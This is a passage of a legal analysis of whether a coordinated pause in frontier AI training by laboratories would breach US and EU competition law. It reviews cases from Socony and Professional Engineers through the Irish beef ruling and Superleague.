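Seven years earlier, in *Appalachian Coals, Inc. v. U. S* (1933), the U.S. Supreme Court had been much more forgiving. Coal producers had appointed one agency to sell all their coal. The agency would seek the best prices it could get, generally without consulting the producers, and share out the orders if it could not sell everything. The industry had its own surplus, "distress coal", which producers shipped before they had a buyer and then dumped on the market. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes's opinion called the plan a "fair and open endeavor" to help the industry recover. Only one justice dissented, according to Ballotpedia's *Appalachian Coals, Inc., et al. v. United States (1933)*.

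The coal producers, who handed their pricing to a common agent, looked more like a cartel than the oil companies, who bought surplus gasoline at the market price. Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting in *Socony*, thought the coal case controlled the oil case because both groups had combined to stop distress sales from dragging down the market. Douglas answered that the cases had little in common except the distress sales. The coal producers had neither the intent nor the power to fix market prices, their coal still faced active competition, and their plan had not yet started. The trial court also kept the power to intervene if the agency unduly restrained trade once it was running.

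Roberts compared the facts of the two cases more convincingly than the majority did, but *Appalachian Coals* supports a safety halt less than it seems to. The producers won only partly because of their good purpose. The Court also relied on their lack of power over prices, which footnote 59 later made irrelevant to a price-fixing charge. Roberts wanted the jury to decide whether the buying had unreasonably restrained competition. He did not propose excusing a harmful agreement because its members meant well.

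### Two uses of purpose

The Supreme Court's treatment of motive in *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918) is more useful to defendants. The Board ran the city's grain exchange, and its 1,600 members included brokers, millers and dealers. At the end of each trading day it held a short session, the "Call", for grain still on its way to Chicago. The Call usually ended by 2 p.m. Under a 1906 rule, any member who bought such grain between the end of the Call and 9:30 a.m. the next business day had to pay the closing bid.

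The government treated the rule as price fixing and argued that an innocent motive could not make it lawful. The trial judge struck out the Board's explanation that the rule shortened members' hours and broke up a monopoly held by four or five warehouse owners. Justice Louis Brandeis held that the judge should have let the Board prove its purpose. In his view, knowing the purpose could help a judge "to interpret facts and to predict consequences", but intention alone could not make a harmful rule lawful or a harmless one unlawful.

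The Board won because of its rule's consequences. The rule covered a small part of the grain trade for a small part of the day and had no appreciable effect on general market prices. It also moved private dealing into a public market, where country dealers received more bids.

Suppose the cement makers agree to shut their kilns for eight hours every night so that the neighbours can sleep. Their combined capacity falls from 4 million tonnes a year to about 2.7 million, still more than the 2.4 million that builders want at the old price. If the firms really care about noise, a court can reasonably predict that they will make up the lost production by day. Now suppose they shut the kilns for twelve hours instead. Capacity falls to 2 million tonnes and the price goes to €55, as it did under the original cap. The neighbours sleep even better, but under Brandeis's test the firms' good intention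 does not offset the higher price.

Similarly, evidence that laboratories fear a catastrophe might help a court predict that they will keep competing for customers during the halt and resume training once a model passes its tests. But it would not show that the halt does customers no harm. Brandeis's point also applies to critics who allege a bad motive. If David Sacks could prove that Anthropic's concern for safety was insincere, a court would have a reason to expect harm, but he would still need to show an agreement that restrains competition.

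### How far does *Socony* reach?

On a strong reading of *Socony*, no motive matters once an agreement falls into a per se category. Much of Douglas's opinion supports this reading. He wrote that Congress had left the courts no power to decide whether a price-fixing scheme was wise, that neither good intentions nor competitive abuses justified one, and that the same rule applied to every industry. Holland & Knight come close to this reading when they advise that no safety justification, "however compelling", is likely to save a pacing agreement that a court classifies as a naked restraint.

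The Court approved the exclusion of evidence about the oil industry's condition when the companies offered it to show a good purpose. If a judge classified a safety halt as per se illegal, the judge could likewise exclude the laboratories' experts on loss of control or biological weapons, and the jury would never consider whether the danger was real. The laboratories would therefore have to persuade the judge that the halt does not belong in a per se category, or obtain a statute that exempts it.

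The narrow reading starts from the oil companies' argument that competition was hurting producers. Douglas's phrases for what he rejected, such as "ruinous competition" and "competitive evils", fit that argument but do not obviously fit a claim that a product may kill people who never bought it. Accepting the companies' excuse would have allowed them to replace competition with a price they considered fairer. A laboratory's lawyer could say that the laboratories are not asking for this, because they object to a physical danger rather than to low prices.

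The case did, however, involve an interest beyond the industry's own, which was conserving oil. Wells that yielded only a few barrels a day held about 40% of the country's known oil reserves. When the price of crude fell below their pumping costs, owners abandoned them, and changes underground made it difficult or impossible to restart them. Douglas set this out as background and recognized that conservation required a higher price, but it did not alter the result. Still, losing oil reserves is far less serious than losing lives, and nobody in *Socony* argued that unrestrained competition would endanger public safety.

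The strong reading better explains Douglas's reasoning, at least for price fixing. His objections to unsupervised private power and to bypassing Congress apply just as well when the members want to protect outsiders. A judge would have to decide how much danger justifies how long a halt, which is hardly easier than finding the right price of gasoline. The narrow reading only leaves open whether preventing risk to third parties can excuse a restraint on competition, and the laboratories would still have to persuade a court that it can.

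Even on the strong reading, one kind of purpose still matters, because Douglas's rule covers combinations formed "for the purpose and with the effect of" moving or steadying a price. He refused to consider why the companies wanted a higher price, but the fact that they wanted one was part of the case against them. Prosecutors proved it partly from internal papers, including a March 1935 memorandum in which one company predicted "further advances" in the tank-car price and a resulting increase at the service station.

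Laboratories that agreed to a halt purely from fear of an accident would lack that purpose. But if a laboratory's finance department had circulated a forecast of how well prices would hold up without new models, a plaintiff would use it much as prosecutors used the oil memorandum. A plaintiff could also attack the halt as a limit on output, without relying on prices, if training counts as output. The laboratories would then need the narrow reading, and whether a court would accept it depends heavily on *Professional Engineers* (1978) and *Superior Court Trial Lawyers* (1990), in which the defendants did claim to be protecting other people.

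## Has American law accepted protecting outsiders as a justification?

The oil companies wanted to save their own industry, but later defendants said they were acting for other people, such as people who drive over bridges or poor people accused of crimes. The Supreme Court was no more receptive to their arguments. Two federal appeals courts gave such aims some weight, but neither case ended with a court upholding the agreement.

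### When the benefit depends on higher prices

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, and from 1964 its code of ethics forbade them to bid against one another on price. A client was supposed to choose an engineer by background and reputation and only then discuss the fee. If they could not agree on a fee, the client had to drop that engineer before approaching another.

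When the government sued in 1972, the Society defended the rule by arguing that giving contracts to the lowest bidder endangered public health and safety. It said that an economical design takes careful, expensive work, so an engineer who has to bid low will skimp. Skimping could cost the client more than the lower fee saved. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, engineering fees were about 5% of construction costs, but the engineer's work accounted for 50% to 80% of those costs. On a $100 million bridge, a client who bargained a tenth off the fee would save $500,000. If the cheaper design wasted 2% of the costs that depended on the engineer, the client would lose between $1 million and $1.6 million.

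Justice John Paul Stevens rejected the safety defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). He pointed out that the ban on competitive bidding could improve safety only by keeping fees up, and he called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The trial judge had made no finding on whether competitive bidding led to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court agreed that he did not need to. Stevens accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective products. But in his view Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better goods as well as cheaper ones, and "the statutory policy precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad".

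A client could still pay extra for a cautious engineer, and an engineer acting alone could refuse to quote a price. The Society broke the law by making that choice for every client. Its safety argument was also not especially convincing, since until 1968 it had let members bid for work abroad where local law or custom called for bids.

Only five of the eight justices who took part joined this reasoning. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, agreed that the rule was illegal, but on the ground that it was far too broad, since it stopped even expert clients with fully specified projects from comparing prices. He would have left open whether a profession could ever defend a rule by citing benefits other than more competition. For example, a medical association's minimum standards of competence may reduce the number of new doctors and still be worth having.

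The defendants in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) had a more sympathetic cause. They were private lawyers who regularly represented poor people charged with crimes in Washington, D.C., and the city paid them $30 an hour for time in court and $20 for other work. In 1983 they agreed to stop taking new cases until the city paid more. The boycott severely disrupted the criminal courts, and the city gave in. The lawyers argued that the old rates had led to hurried and inadequate defense work, which undermined their clients' constitutional right to counsel.

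Stevens, who also wrote this opinion, assumed that the old rates were too low, that the increase improved representation, and that the city would not have granted it without a boycott. The U.S. Supreme Court still held the agreement illegal because it was a naked restraint on price and output, which social justifications could not make lawful. All nine justices joined that part of the opinion. Three dissented from a later part because they wanted courts to be more cautious about applying the per se rule to a boycott with a political message.

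This precedent may be a bigger problem for a halt than the engineers' case. The lawyers' clients were criminal defendants who did not pay for their services, and most could not go elsewhere. The lawyers could therefore say that they were protecting people who had no part in negotiating the price, but this did not help their case.

The lawyers did want a pay rise, though, and the Court relied on that when it distinguished *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). In that case the First Amendment's protection of free speech had shielded Black residents of a Mississippi county who boycotted white merchants to demand civil rights. Those residents sought no commercial advantage. A laboratory that expected to lose money from a halt might claim to resemble them more than the lawyers. But the residents were customers making a political protest, while the laboratories would be competitors trying to prevent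 an accident. If the laboratories refused to train until Congress passed an AI law, the halt would at least be a protest, but it would also resemble the lawyers' boycott. The Court held that seeking favourable legislation was not enough to bring that boycott under *Noerr*, which protects joint lobbying.

### A social mission and what customers want

The Court took up social aims again in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). Players had sued the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most American college sport, over its limits on what colleges could give athletes. A trial judge struck down the limits on education-related benefits, such as postgraduate scholarships and paid internships, but left the other limits on pay in place. The NCAA argued on appeal that its members were not ordinary businesses and that amateur sport served the social purposes of higher education.

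All nine justices ruled for the players. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Court had regularly refused to give restraints special treatment for serving social goals beyond competition, and he cited the engineers' and trial lawyers' cases. He added that the NCAA could ask Congress for an exemption if college sport deserved one. The ruling leaves much less room for the exceptions Blackmun had wanted to keep possible.

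The NCAA had some success when it defended amateurism as a benefit to customers. The trial judge accepted that some fans value college sport because the players are not paid like professionals. To that extent, limits on pay keep a distinct product on the market, and courts can take that benefit into account under the rule of reason.

A laboratory could describe safety in the same way. Suppose banks and hospitals will not buy a new model until they are confident it won't attack their systems. A joint pause for testing might give them that confidence and increase sales. A court would still ask why one cautious laboratory could not win those customers by itself. The argument also leaves out most of the people a halt is supposed to protect, because they will never be customers.

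### Financial aid and chiropractors

*United States v. Brown University* (1993), decided by the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, is more helpful to defendants. The eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it, and to calculate need by a common method. Each spring they also met to agree on how much the family of each student admitted to more than one of them should pay. A student with several offers therefore faced much the same price at each university and could not bargain. The Justice Department called this price fixing. The Ivy League universities settled, but MIT went to trial and argued that the money saved by not bidding for the most sought-after students paid for aid to poorer ones.

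The trial judge gave that argument little weight and ruled against MIT after a shortened analysis. The appeals court treated financial aid as commerce, so Section 1 applied, but the court refused to use the per se rule, partly because the universities were non-profit and claimed an altruistic motive. It sent the case back and told the judge to consider whether the agreement had improved the quality of education and widened choice by letting needy students attend. MIT and the government settled in December 1993, before a second trial, so no court decided that the agreement was lawful. Congress passed a limited exemption for colleges that admit students without regard to their ability to pay, and let it expire in 2022.

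The decision helps laboratories most at characterization, when a court decides whether an agreement belongs in the per se category, because MIT's unselfish motive was one of the court's reasons for doubting that its agreement did. But the court could believe in MIT's altruism more easily because MIT had no shareholders. Anthropic has a stated public purpose, but it also has shareholders and billions of dollars in sales. Applied Antitrust's *Antitrust Law*, a teaching outline, notes that even non-profit bodies are subject to Section 1 when they restrain commerce. The benefits MIT claimed also went to students, who were the universities' customers or wanted to be. The appeals court could describe those benefits as more choice and better quality, which would be hard to do for a lower risk to bystanders.

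*Wilk v. American Medical Association* came closer to a true safety defense. The association (AMA) treated chiropractic as an unscientific cult, and its ethics code barred doctors from professional dealings with unscientific practitioners. Chester Wilk and other chiropractors sued in 1976 over what they called a boycott. A jury found for the AMA, but in 1983 the federal appeals court in Chicago ordered a new trial because the jury instructions had given too much scope to considerations other than competition. The court did allow a "patient care" defense, for which the AMA would have to prove four things:

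1. It was genuinely concerned about scientific method in the care of its doctors' patients.
2. The concern was objectively reasonable.
3. The concern was the main motive for the boycott.
4. A measure less restrictive of competition could not have met the concern adequately.

At the second trial, in 1987, the judge accepted that the AMA's concern was genuine and its main motive. But by the 1970s there was evidence that some chiropractic treatment worked, and the AMA could not show that its concern had stayed reasonable until the boycott ended in 1980. It could also have met the concern in less restrictive ways, such as a public information campaign. The judge ordered the AMA to stop, and the appeals court affirmed in 1990.

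Laboratories might do better than the AMA on the fourth requirement, because a laboratory that pauses alone mostly lets a rival take the lead. But the 1983 opinion expressly limited the defense to patients for whom doctors had taken professional responsibility. The halt's defenders rely on concern for the health and safety of the general public, which under that opinion did not justify restraining competition, however sincere and well informed the concern was.

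*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, explores a way around this based on the special treatment of professions. A professional body like the American Medical Association would adopt an ethical rule against building unsafe AI. The paper argues that this rule might qualify for the rule of reason if it did not directly affect prices or output and if it corrected a market failure, such as clients knowing less than the professionals they hire. It does not claim that the rule would then be lawful. A halt agreed by companies would not be a professional body's rule, and it would probably directly limit what the companies produce.

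### Coal output and the climate

The closest recent dispute is a lawsuit over coal. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, asset managers with large stakes in competing coal producers, in a federal court in Texas. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of the complaint in *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, the states alleged that the firms used their combined shareholdings and votes to press the producers to cut output. Their evidence of an agreement included the firms' membership of two investor alliances on climate change, the Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative and Climate Action 100+. The states argued that concern about the climate did not excuse an illegal agreement.

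The states also allege that the firms' environmental goals were a cover and that the firms profited from their stakes in coal (Claims Journal, 2025). If that is right, the scheme worked like the cement makers' cap.

On 22 May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a brief giving the government's view of a case between other parties. According to the FTC's announcement, public and industry-wide initiatives can violate the Sherman Act "even when purportedly justified out of social concerns". That is a conventional statement of the law after the engineers' and trial lawyers' cases. The politics were more unusual, because FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson described the filing as part of the administration's mission to "protect coal".

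Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the case proceed on 1 August 2025. Because he was deciding a motion to dismiss, he had to assume that the states' allegations were true and ask whether they would amount to a violation, as ESG Dive explains. He ruled that the states had adequately alleged an agreement and harm to competition through lower coal output and higher prices in certain markets between 2019 and 2022. According to ESG Today, he warned that the states "may ultimately be unable to prove" their claims, and conceded that they had no direct evidence of a conspiracy and that the circumstantial evidence made for "a close call".

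The firms' alleged moral purpose counted against them. When competitors behave alike, a plaintiff needs further evidence, called a "plus factor", suggesting that they agreed to do so. The Climate Litigation Database reports that Kernodle accepted the firms' alleged "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as one plus factor. By the same reasoning, if several laboratories declared the same fear of catastrophe and then postponed training at the same time, a plaintiff could use that shared fear to help prove they had agreed to postpone it.

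Vanguard settled in February 2026 while denying that it had broken the law. It agreed to pay $29.5 million and, for five years, not to urge any company to cut carbon emissions. It also agreed to stay out of organizations that advocate specific targets for output or emissions. BlackRock and State Street kept litigating, and in March they asked the judge to dismiss some of the claims, arguing that electricity buyers are too far removed from the coal market to support them (Law360, *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*). Perera (2026), in *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*, quotes their description of a chain that "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties". The states opposed the motion. Jarvis (2026), in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*, reported on 2 November that the firms had narrowed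 the suit, though claims by Iowa and Nebraska on behalf of their electricity consumers survived.

The case may end without a judgment on the facts. Democrats are about to take over as attorneys general in several states, including Texas and Iowa. Observers cited in *AG Flips May Expand Dem Coalitions, Imperil BlackRock Case* (Koenig, 2026) think the change could end the suit.

No judge in the case has decided whether a real benefit to the climate could justify a higher coal price. BlackRock publicly denies that there was a conspiracy, and Berman Tabacco's *Federal judge allows multi state antitrust action to proceed*, a law firm's account, quotes it calling the states' theory "absurd". Laboratories that signed a halt could hardly deny having an agreement, so they would depend much more on justifying it. Judging by federal agencies' recent conduct, they could expect little help from them.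 PYMNTS's *Guilt By (Climate) Association* observes that competition authorities in most advanced economies have endorsed some cooperation between rivals on sustainability, but that American enforcers have not.

### Harm that no customer pays for

If the precedents are this unfavourable, a laboratory has to argue that catastrophic AI risk differs from anything the Supreme Court was considering when it decided them. Competition protects buyers because they can buy elsewhere. Someone who never bought the product cannot do that, so its price may not reflect the danger to that person.

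Suppose that training a new model would earn its developer $3 billion and give customers another $4 billion of value beyond what they pay, but would also carry a 1-in-1,000 risk of an accident that would cost outsiders $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, which exceeds the total gains of $7 billion, yet the developer and its customers both gain. A customer who switched to a more cautious developer would give up some of the benefit and hardly change the risk.

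Liability law would not fully correct this, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. If the developer is worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it listed its shares, it could expect to pay at most $1.5 billion on average, and it would still gain from training. Felstead suggests that a court might treat some pauses more leniently for a similar reason: the risks of frontier AI fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction.

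Stevens had already addressed much of this in his opinion in the engineers' case. He listed cars, drugs, aircraft components and other products that can seriously harm "individuals or ... the public at large" if they are badly made. That danger extends to people who are not customers, such as someone on the ground when an aircraft crashes. He nevertheless wrote that exceptions for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", and that judges could not protect the public "by conferring monopoly privileges on the manufacturers".

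A laboratory's lawyer can reply that the engineers made a different argument, that price competition would lower the quality of what clients bought. Stevens could answer that clients who are free to compare offers will look for safety and durability as well as a low price. That answer works reasonably well for a bridge, whose owner loses money and reputation if it collapses, but not in the numerical example, where nobody who chooses between models bears much of the harm. In addition, the engineers' rule could make people safer only by raising fees. A halt could reduce the danger even if the price of existing models fell, so its defenders need not claim that price competition is harmful.

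This reply identifies a real weakness in the Court's economics, but probably not one serious enough to change the legal result. Stevens said he would reach the same conclusion "even assuming occasional exceptions to the presumed consequences of competition". Harm to outsiders, which economists call an externality, is a textbook exception and a common one. Carmakers could cite the danger to pedestrians as a reason to agree not to build heavier vehicles, and chemical companies could cite harm to their neighbours as a reason to agree to close plants.

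The laboratories could propose limiting the defense to cases where the possible damage exceeds what the companies could pay. That limit would exclude ordinary car crashes but still cover the $10 trillion accident. But a judge would also have to estimate how likely the accident was. If the risk in the example is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the average harm drops to $1 billion and training does far more good than harm. AI experts' estimates of the risk differ by more than tenfold, so a judge would face the kind of question that courts are supposed to avoid under *Socony*.

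A recent climate case points the same way. Michigan accused four oil companies and their trade association of conspiring since 1979 to suppress renewable energy. A federal judge dismissed the suit on 22 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Michigan's Novel Antitrust Climate Suit Against Energy Companies Dismissed*. He accepted that overcharges for energy could be an antitrust injury, the kind of harm competition law exists to remedy, but found the link between the alleged conspiracy and the overcharges too weak. The state's costs of coping with climate change did not qualify, because they were at most collateral damage to the markets in question. The ruling was about who may sue, and a court could in principle allow defendants to cite a broader range of harms in justification. Still, defendants will find it difficult to justify an agreement by the harm it prevents outside the market if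 such harm does not count when a cartel causes it.

In a footnote, Stevens did recognize public safety as a legitimate purpose. He noted that courts had upheld marketing restrictions that had no anticompetitive effect and were ancillary to a seller's main purpose of protecting the public from harm or itself from liability. His example was *Tripoli v. Wella* (1970), in which a manufacturer of professional hair products stopped a dealer from reselling them to the general public. Wella was one company controlling how dealers sold its own goods, and its rivals remained free to sell theirs. Laboratories that agreed with each other to stop training would have trouble showing that their agreement had no anticompetitive effect.

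A trial judge cannot overrule the engineers' case and could only distinguish it. If the laboratories relied on that distinction and lost, private plaintiffs could recover three times their damages.

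## How did the Irish beef ruling treat an agreement's other aims?

Unlike an American court applying the per se rule, a European court considers why the laboratories agreed to a halt. It gives their reasons little weight when deciding whether the prohibition applies, and more when they ask for an exemption. The leading ruling is *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008), known as *BIDS*, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union judged a crisis cartel of slaughterhouses. The firms had formed the society and acted openly and on official advice.

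### The plan to shrink Irish beef processing

Ireland had too much capacity for slaughtering cattle and boning the meat. Trstenjak (2008), in *Opinion of Advocate General Trstenjak*, gave two causes. Processors had received generous support for building plants, whatever the demand for beef. They had also built for a seasonal rush, but breeders later spread the supply of cattle across the year. By the time of the case, capacity exceeded needs by about 32% even at the seasonal peak. (An Advocate General gives the Court an independent opinion before the judges decide.)

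In 1998 consultants working for the government and the industry recommended reducing the number of processors from 20 to between four and six. They also recommended that the firms that stayed should compensate those that left. A task force set up by the agriculture minister agreed the following year. In 2002 the ten principal processors, with about 93% of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society to carry out a plan with these terms:

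- Some members, the "goers", would leave the industry. Their plants could process about 420,000 cattle a year, roughly 25% of the industry's capacity.
- The remaining members, the "stayers", would fund the compensation through a levy. Each would pay €2 for every animal up to its usual volume and €11 for every animal above it.
- The goers would close their plants. They could sell the equipment only outside the island of Ireland, or to stayers as spare parts and back-up.
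- The goers would keep the land out of beef processing for five years, and would not compete in Irish beef processing for two.

Under such a plan, three of the firms in the cement example would pay the fourth to close. Capacity would fall from 4 million tonnes to 3 million, still well above the 2.4 million that builders want at €40. The Irish plan was therefore milder than the cement makers' cap, which left builders short of cement from the start. The Irish processors also did not agree on prices or set output quotas.

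But the levy did discourage growth. Suppose a stayer usually slaughters 100,000 cattle a year and so owes €200,000. If it wins another 10,000 from a rival, it owes €110,000 more. The rival would have paid only €20,000 to process the same animals within its own usual volume.

### Why curing overcapacity was no answer

The Irish Competition Authority objected to the plan and went to court in June 2003. The High Court ruled for the processors in 2006, partly because it expected neither a shortage of capacity nor higher prices. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether such a plan restricted competition by object, in which case the Authority would not need to prove its effects.

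The society said that its purpose was to make the industry more competitive and that it did not want to harm consumers. The processors that stayed in the market could meet all demand and would remain free to set their own prices and output. Up to 90% of demand came from abroad, and in Ireland four large retailers had enough buying power to resist the processors. The society thought the object category covered only obvious cartels, such as agreements to fix prices or share out markets.

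The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected these arguments. It held that even if the processors intended only to remedy a crisis and not to restrict competition, their intention was "irrelevant" to the prohibition in what is now Article 101(1). An agreement can restrict competition by object even if it "also pursues other legitimate objectives". The processors could rely on those objectives only under what is now Article 101(3), and they would have to prove that the plan met its conditions for exemption.

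The Court reasoned that each business must decide for itself how to act on the market. Without the plan, the processors could have raised their profits only by competing harder or by merging. The plan let them avoid both and share the cost of shrinking the industry. The limits on plants and land also kept newcomers out, since taking over an old plant cost much less than building one.

Trstenjak had already answered the argument that nobody would go short of beef. Suppose a market has two suppliers, each with far more capacity than it needs, and one agrees with the other to close. The remaining supplier can serve every customer, so total output doesn't change, but customers now face a monopoly. She described the Irish plan as the "buying off" of competition. She also noted that the government had financed the study and its task force had urged the industry to act on it, but said this did not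 amount to compulsion. Official encouragement did not protect the oil companies in *Socony* under American law, and it would not have protected them under European law either.

The European Commission (2008) welcomed the ruling the day it appeared, saying it confirmed that agreements between competitors to restrict capacity or production are hardcore restrictions.

The processors could still seek an exemption, and in 2009 the Irish Supreme Court returned the case to the High Court to consider one. The European Commission submitted observations, only the fourth time it had intervened this way before a national court, according to *Beef Industry Development Society Investigation* (2011), a case summary by the CCPC, the Irish competition agency. In January 2011, before the High Court could rule, the society withdrew its claim and agreed to contribute substantially to the competition authority's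 costs.

The European Commission was once more lenient. In decisions on synthetic fibres (1984) and Dutch bricks (1994), it accepted that manufacturers might qualify for exemption when they cut capacity together, because their overcapacity was structural and would outlast a normal slump. The Competition Authority's *Notice on Agreements to Reduce Capacity* (2011) concluded that this approach no longer fitted the Commission's guidelines.

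### Objective aims and private reasons

Courts still examine an agreement's objectives when they decide whether it restricts competition by object, which seems hard to reconcile with *BIDS*. Two later rulings explain what kind of objective courts look for.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-67/13 P Groupement des cartes bancaires (CB) v Commission* (2014), known as *Cartes Bancaires*, concerned fees within a French payment card network. Such a network needs banks both to issue cards and to sign up shops that accept them. In 2002 the network introduced three fees, one of them on banks that issued many cards but signed up few shops. The Commission condemned the fees in 2007. The General Court, the EU's lower court, agreed that their object was to hold back new entrants, and compared the fee on those banks with the beef processors' levy on growth.

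The Court of Justice set that decision aside. In its view, the General Court had shown only that the fees could restrict competition, and had not explained why they were harmful enough to condemn without proof of effects. At most, their object was to make banks pay towards a network that other members had built up, which is not harmful by nature.

In its full judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union linked the object category to experience. It reasoned that price-fixing cartels so reliably reduce output and raise prices that proving these effects again in each case would be redundant. For other agreements, it told judges to look at the terms, the objectives, and the economic and legal context, including the nature of the product. Authorities may consider whether the parties intended to restrict competition, but need not prove that they did.

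The second ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023), concerned a planned new competition for football clubs. FIFA and UEFA, football's world and European governing bodies, required their prior approval for any such competition and threatened to exclude clubs and players that joined an unapproved one. The Court confirmed that judges must interpret the object category strictly, and said the relevant aims are the "objective aims which that conduct seeks to achieve from a competition standpoint". A lack of intention to restrict competition is "not decisive", and neither is the pursuit of legitimate objectives.

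An objective aim in this sense is roughly what an agreement would do to competition if everyone complied with it. The cement makers' cap would reduce the supply of cement, and the Irish plan would leave fewer processors. The owners' motive, whether to save jobs or to get rich, is a separate question. "Not decisive" is a little softer than the 2008 wording, "irrelevant", but the Court cited *BIDS* in the same sentence, so it probably did not mean to change the rule.

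A laboratory's bad intentions would therefore carry more weight than its good ones. Its own price forecasts could be used against it, as in *Socony*, but board minutes showing sincere alarm about catastrophe would not take the halt out of the object category.

*Superleague* also shows that an agreement's legality can depend on its details. The Court accepted that approval rules are legitimate in principle, because football needs a common calendar and common conditions of play. But these rules restricted competition by object, because no transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria limited the power of FIFA and UEFA, which organized competitions of their own.

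### Accountants, athletes and the public interest

European law lets some restrictions fall entirely outside Article 101(1) because they serve the public interest. This line of cases began with *Wouters* (2002), where the Court of Justice of the European Union reviewed a Dutch Bar rule that banned partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The Bar wanted to protect clients and the administration of justice, and accountants had no comparable duty of professional secrecy. As Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception* recounts, the Court recognized that the rule could distort competition. It still found no infringement, because the Bar could reasonably have thought the rule necessary for the proper practice of law.

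In *Meca-Medina* (2006) the Court applied the same reasoning to the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping rules. Their limit on nandrolone, a steroid, restricted how athletes could compete for a living, but the rules also protected athletes' health and the fairness of sport.

In *Superleague* the Court of Justice of the European Union summarized what defendants in such cases must show:

1. The restriction pursues a legitimate objective in the public interest that is not in itself anticompetitive.
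2. The means are genuinely necessary for that objective.
3. Any inherent restriction of competition goes no further than necessary, and in particular does not eliminate all competition.

The *Wouters* conditions would suit a laboratory better than anything in the American cases. They allow a European court to come close to weighing safety against competition, which Justice Stevens refused to do in *Professional Engineers*. They also do not require customers to share in the benefit, and the Court described them as less strict than those of Article 101(3).

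However, in *Superleague*, the Court also held that the *Wouters* line of cases does not cover restrictions by object, whatever public interest the parties invoke and even if a professional or sporting body made the rules. A court can apply *Wouters* only after finding that an agreement is not harmful by nature. If the agreement is a restriction by object, the parties can seek an exemption only under Article 101(3). Monti (2024), in *The Object Identity*, describes the Court's position as an "object presumption" that applies equally to Article 101 and to Article 102, the ban on abusing a dominant position. He thinks it adds new problems to an already problematic approach.

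### A halt as *BIDS* with another aim

A regulator could base much of its case against a halt on the Irish judgment. Under a halt, the leading laboratories would replace separate decisions about training with a common policy. Without one, each would have to keep racing or pause alone and risk losing customers. The agreement would spare them that choice, much as the Irish plan spared the processors from having to compete harder or merge.

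From a competition standpoint, the objective aim of a halt is that no signatory develops a better model for some time, even if the laboratories say their objective is safety. The halt reduces the danger by causing that delay, so the delay is not a side effect. The laboratories' argument that customers could still buy today's models resembles the processors' argument that the stayers could meet all the demand. Trstenjak wrote that Article 101(1) protects competition's role in supplying consumers with innovative products as well as cheap ones.

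She recognized an exception for agreements whose objective promotes competition or is neutral towards it, but she would not apply it to the processors, because raising profits by cutting capacity inevitably restricted competition. Making AI safer by having rivals withhold their next models restricts competition just as directly, even though preventing an accident sounds like a neutral objective.

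The Commission has also applied the object category to agreements on matters other than price and output. In 2021 it did so for an agreement among German carmakers to limit the development of emissions-cleaning technology.

### Why a court might keep a halt out of the object category

The laboratories could argue from *Cartes Bancaires* that experience is what justifies condemning an agreement without proof of effects. Courts have seen many producers cut capacity and know the usual results, but they have very little experience of rivals halting a product's development because it might kill people who never bought it.

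The economic context differs too, because the Court found that the Irish plan was intended to improve the processors' profitability, while a halt could reduce the laboratories' profits. The context also includes the nature of the product, and in *Superleague* the Court took football's special features seriously before it condemned the rules. A laboratory could argue that a technology that could cause a catastrophe deserves at least as much attention.

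The terms of the halt may matter more than any of this. Suppose four laboratories agree to stop all frontier training for six months. A laboratory that could show its model was safe would still have to stop, so the agreement suppresses rivalry whether or not a particular model is dangerous. Suppose instead that each laboratory agrees only to hold back a model that fails a published test run by an independent body, and to resume work once it fixes the problem. The laboratory that solves the safety problem first would still get ahead. A court could say that the objective aim of this second agreement is to enforce a standard, much as the French card fees enforced a contribution.

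*Coordinated pausing* falls between these two versions, because one laboratory's failed test would also stop its rivals' work on similar models. The testing body's independence also matters, because if the signatories could choose tests that their own models pass and a newcomer's fail, they would have the same conflict of interest as FIFA and UEFA.

The six-month stop would probably be a restriction by object. The Irish processors also argued that their plan resembled no known cartel, and the Court replied that the treaty's list of prohibited agreements is not exhaustive. Since *Cartes Bancaires*, a court has needed to give a fuller explanation than that, but it could do so here without much difficulty, because customers lose the improvements that competition would have brought in that time when nearly all the leading developers stop developing. The agreement based on individual tests has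 a reasonable chance of not being a restriction by object, but it is hardly a joint halt, since a laboratory whose models keep passing never has to stop.

### What the laboratories would gain by escaping it

An agreement that does not restrict competition by object may still be illegal because of its effects. When the French banks' case returned to the General Court, the court ruled in 2016 that their three fees did have the effect of restricting competition (Canapa, 2016, *Groupement des Cartes Bancaires (referral to the General Court)*). An authority assessing a halt would have to compare competition with and without the agreement. It could point to how quickly customers move to the newest models, which makes a six-month delay unlikely to look trivial.

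The laboratories could then rely on *Wouters*, and preventing a catastrophe is surely a legitimate objective in the public interest. It would be harder to show that the halt was necessary. An authority could ask why the laboratories stopped training instead of only delaying the release of dangerous models. They might answer that a model can escape or be stolen before its release, and cite the July attack on Hugging Face. That answer is weaker if developers outside the agreement keep training, because the halt might then only postpone the danger.

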